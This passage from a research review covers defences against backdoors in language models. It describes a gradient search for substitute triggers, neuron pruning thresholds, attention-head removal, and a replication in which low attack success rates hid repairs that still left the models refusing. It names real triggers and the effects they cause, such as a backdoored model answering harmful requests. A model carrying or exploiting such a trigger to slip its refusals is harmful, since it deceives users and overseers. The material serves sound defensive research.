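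Removing all the trigger heads in such a model would probably damage its normal language ability. The other backdoors described here came from brief fine-tuning or direct changes to the weights, so they may be easier to separate from the model's normal abilities than those an attacker plants during initial training.

### Searching for a substitute trigger

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) try to remove backdoors without using triggered examples. Their method targets backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They found that the trigger makes the hidden states of harmful requests more like those of harmless ones, so the defender looks for a short string with the same effect.

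The search looks for a string that makes the model's outputs for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones. It starts with three exclamation marks. In each round, it uses gradients to list promising replacements for each token, tries a random batch of single-token replacements from the list, and keeps the one that works best. The defender then tests the string on harmful requests and accepts it if it succeeds often enough.

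The resulting strings look nothing like the real triggers. For a Llama-3.1-8B model whose trigger was "Discussing OpenAI", the search found "courthouseinement below". This string worked on 86.8% of the test requests, compared with 86.5% for the real trigger.

Fragments of the triggers also activated the backdoors, which may help explain why substitutes exist. On Llama-2-7B, "BadMagic" worked on 70% of 50 requests and "Bad" alone on 34%. As with reconstructed triggers for images, finding a string that works doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor.

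Next, the defender compares each neuron's average activation on harmful requests with the string, *t*, and its average on ordinary inputs, *n*. The ordinary inputs include both harmless requests and harmful ones without the string. If both averages are positive, the method flags the neuron when

*t* − *n* > η and (*t* − *n*) / *n* > λ

With η = 1 and λ = 0.25, a neuron that rises from 2 to 3.5 meets both conditions, but one that rises from 6 to 7.2 does not, because its increase is only 20%. In some parts of the MLP, the method also flags neurons whose average changes sign and shifts by more than η. It then multiplies the flagged neurons' weights by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. The paper gives this factor as 0.01 in its settings but recommends 0.1 in the text, because very low values damaged the models.

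The defender used 50 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Li, Han and colleagues tested the repair on 712 other harmful requests, against four attacks on each of five models. The table gives the average ASR. Where the table shows two values for the new method, the first is from the paper's summary and the second is the average of the paper's results for the individual attacks.

| Model | No defence | Fine-tuning on safety data | Critical neuron isolation pruning |
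|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 54.1% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 52.7% | 0.3% or 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 2.1% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% or 2.1% |

The summary gives an average of 2.9%, while the individual results imply about 3.4%. The repair changed about 0.1% of the neurons and kept about 97% of the models' ordinary performance. Its advantage over safety fine-tuning comes almost entirely from the two Llama models, because fine-tuning had already brought ASR to about 3% or less on the other three.

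The paper also reports an average ASR of 2.5% with the original triggers, but does not make clear whether these triggers also guided the pruning. A defender would have to prune with the substitutes and hope that this disables the real trigger.

The method comes closer than SafeSeek or *Backdoor Attribution* to handling an unknown backdoor, but the tests made its task somewhat easier. Li, Han and colleagues accepted a substitute trigger only if its success rate exceeded 90% of the original trigger's rate, which a real defender would not know. They also took the defender's harmful requests from the benchmark they used to plant some of the backdoors. Because the search looks for strings that stop the model from refusing, it would probably miss a backdoor that makes the model mislabel news or refuse harmless requests.

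*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) also targets unknown backdoors, by planting known ones in the model so that the two kinds gather in the same place. To find which heads matter, it makes one head at a time attend equally to the current token and all earlier ones. In the most important layers, this lowered ASR by 38% to 60%. By contrast, removing the two highest-scoring heads left ASR at 100% for the refusal backdoor in *Backdoor Attribution*.

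### When a low ASR hides a poor repair

The LessWrong replication tested whether models repaired with *Backdoor Attribution* gave useful answers again. Its author planted the refusal backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B, then set the highest-scoring heads to zero. The table shows ASR on 256 triggered requests held out from fine-tuning, counting an attack as successful only if the response contained the attacker's exact sentence.

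| Heads removed | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 99.6% |
| 8 | 82.8% | 98.8% |
| 16 | 84.8% | 98.1% |
| 32 | 74.2% | 65.2% |

The author then had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort the responses into good answers, strange answers, wrong answers and refusals. The author checked 280 responses and agreed with Gemini on 256. After reviewing the disagreements, the author attributed 13 errors to Gemini and 11 to their own labelling.

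Removing 32 attention heads from Llama-2-7B seemed to stop about a third of the attacks, but the model still refused about 99% of the triggered requests. In 58 of the 256 responses, it had only reworded the refusal to something like "We are sorry".

On Qwen2.5-7B, removing heads produced more good answers to triggered requests, but also more wrong ones. The model also became worse at answering requests without the trigger and began to refuse some of them. This damage started with two heads removed, before ASR had fallen, so no number of removed heads gave a benefit without also harming the model.

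Subtracting the backdoor vector had a similar problem. On Llama-2-7B, subtracting it at layer 20 gave the lowest ASR, but 69.5% of the responses were "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers, so choosing the layer by ASR would have led to a much worse repair.

To measure how far normal behaviour had returned, the author defined a behavioural attack success rate:

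1 − (share of good answers after the repair) / (share expected without the trigger)

The behavioural rate is 0% if the trigger no longer affects answer quality and 100% if it leaves no good answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, the backdoor vector reduced the ordinary attack success rate (ASR) by about 75%. But even at the best layer, only 20.7% of the answers to triggered requests were good, compared with an expected 73.8%. The behavioural rate was still 72%, down from 99% before the repair.
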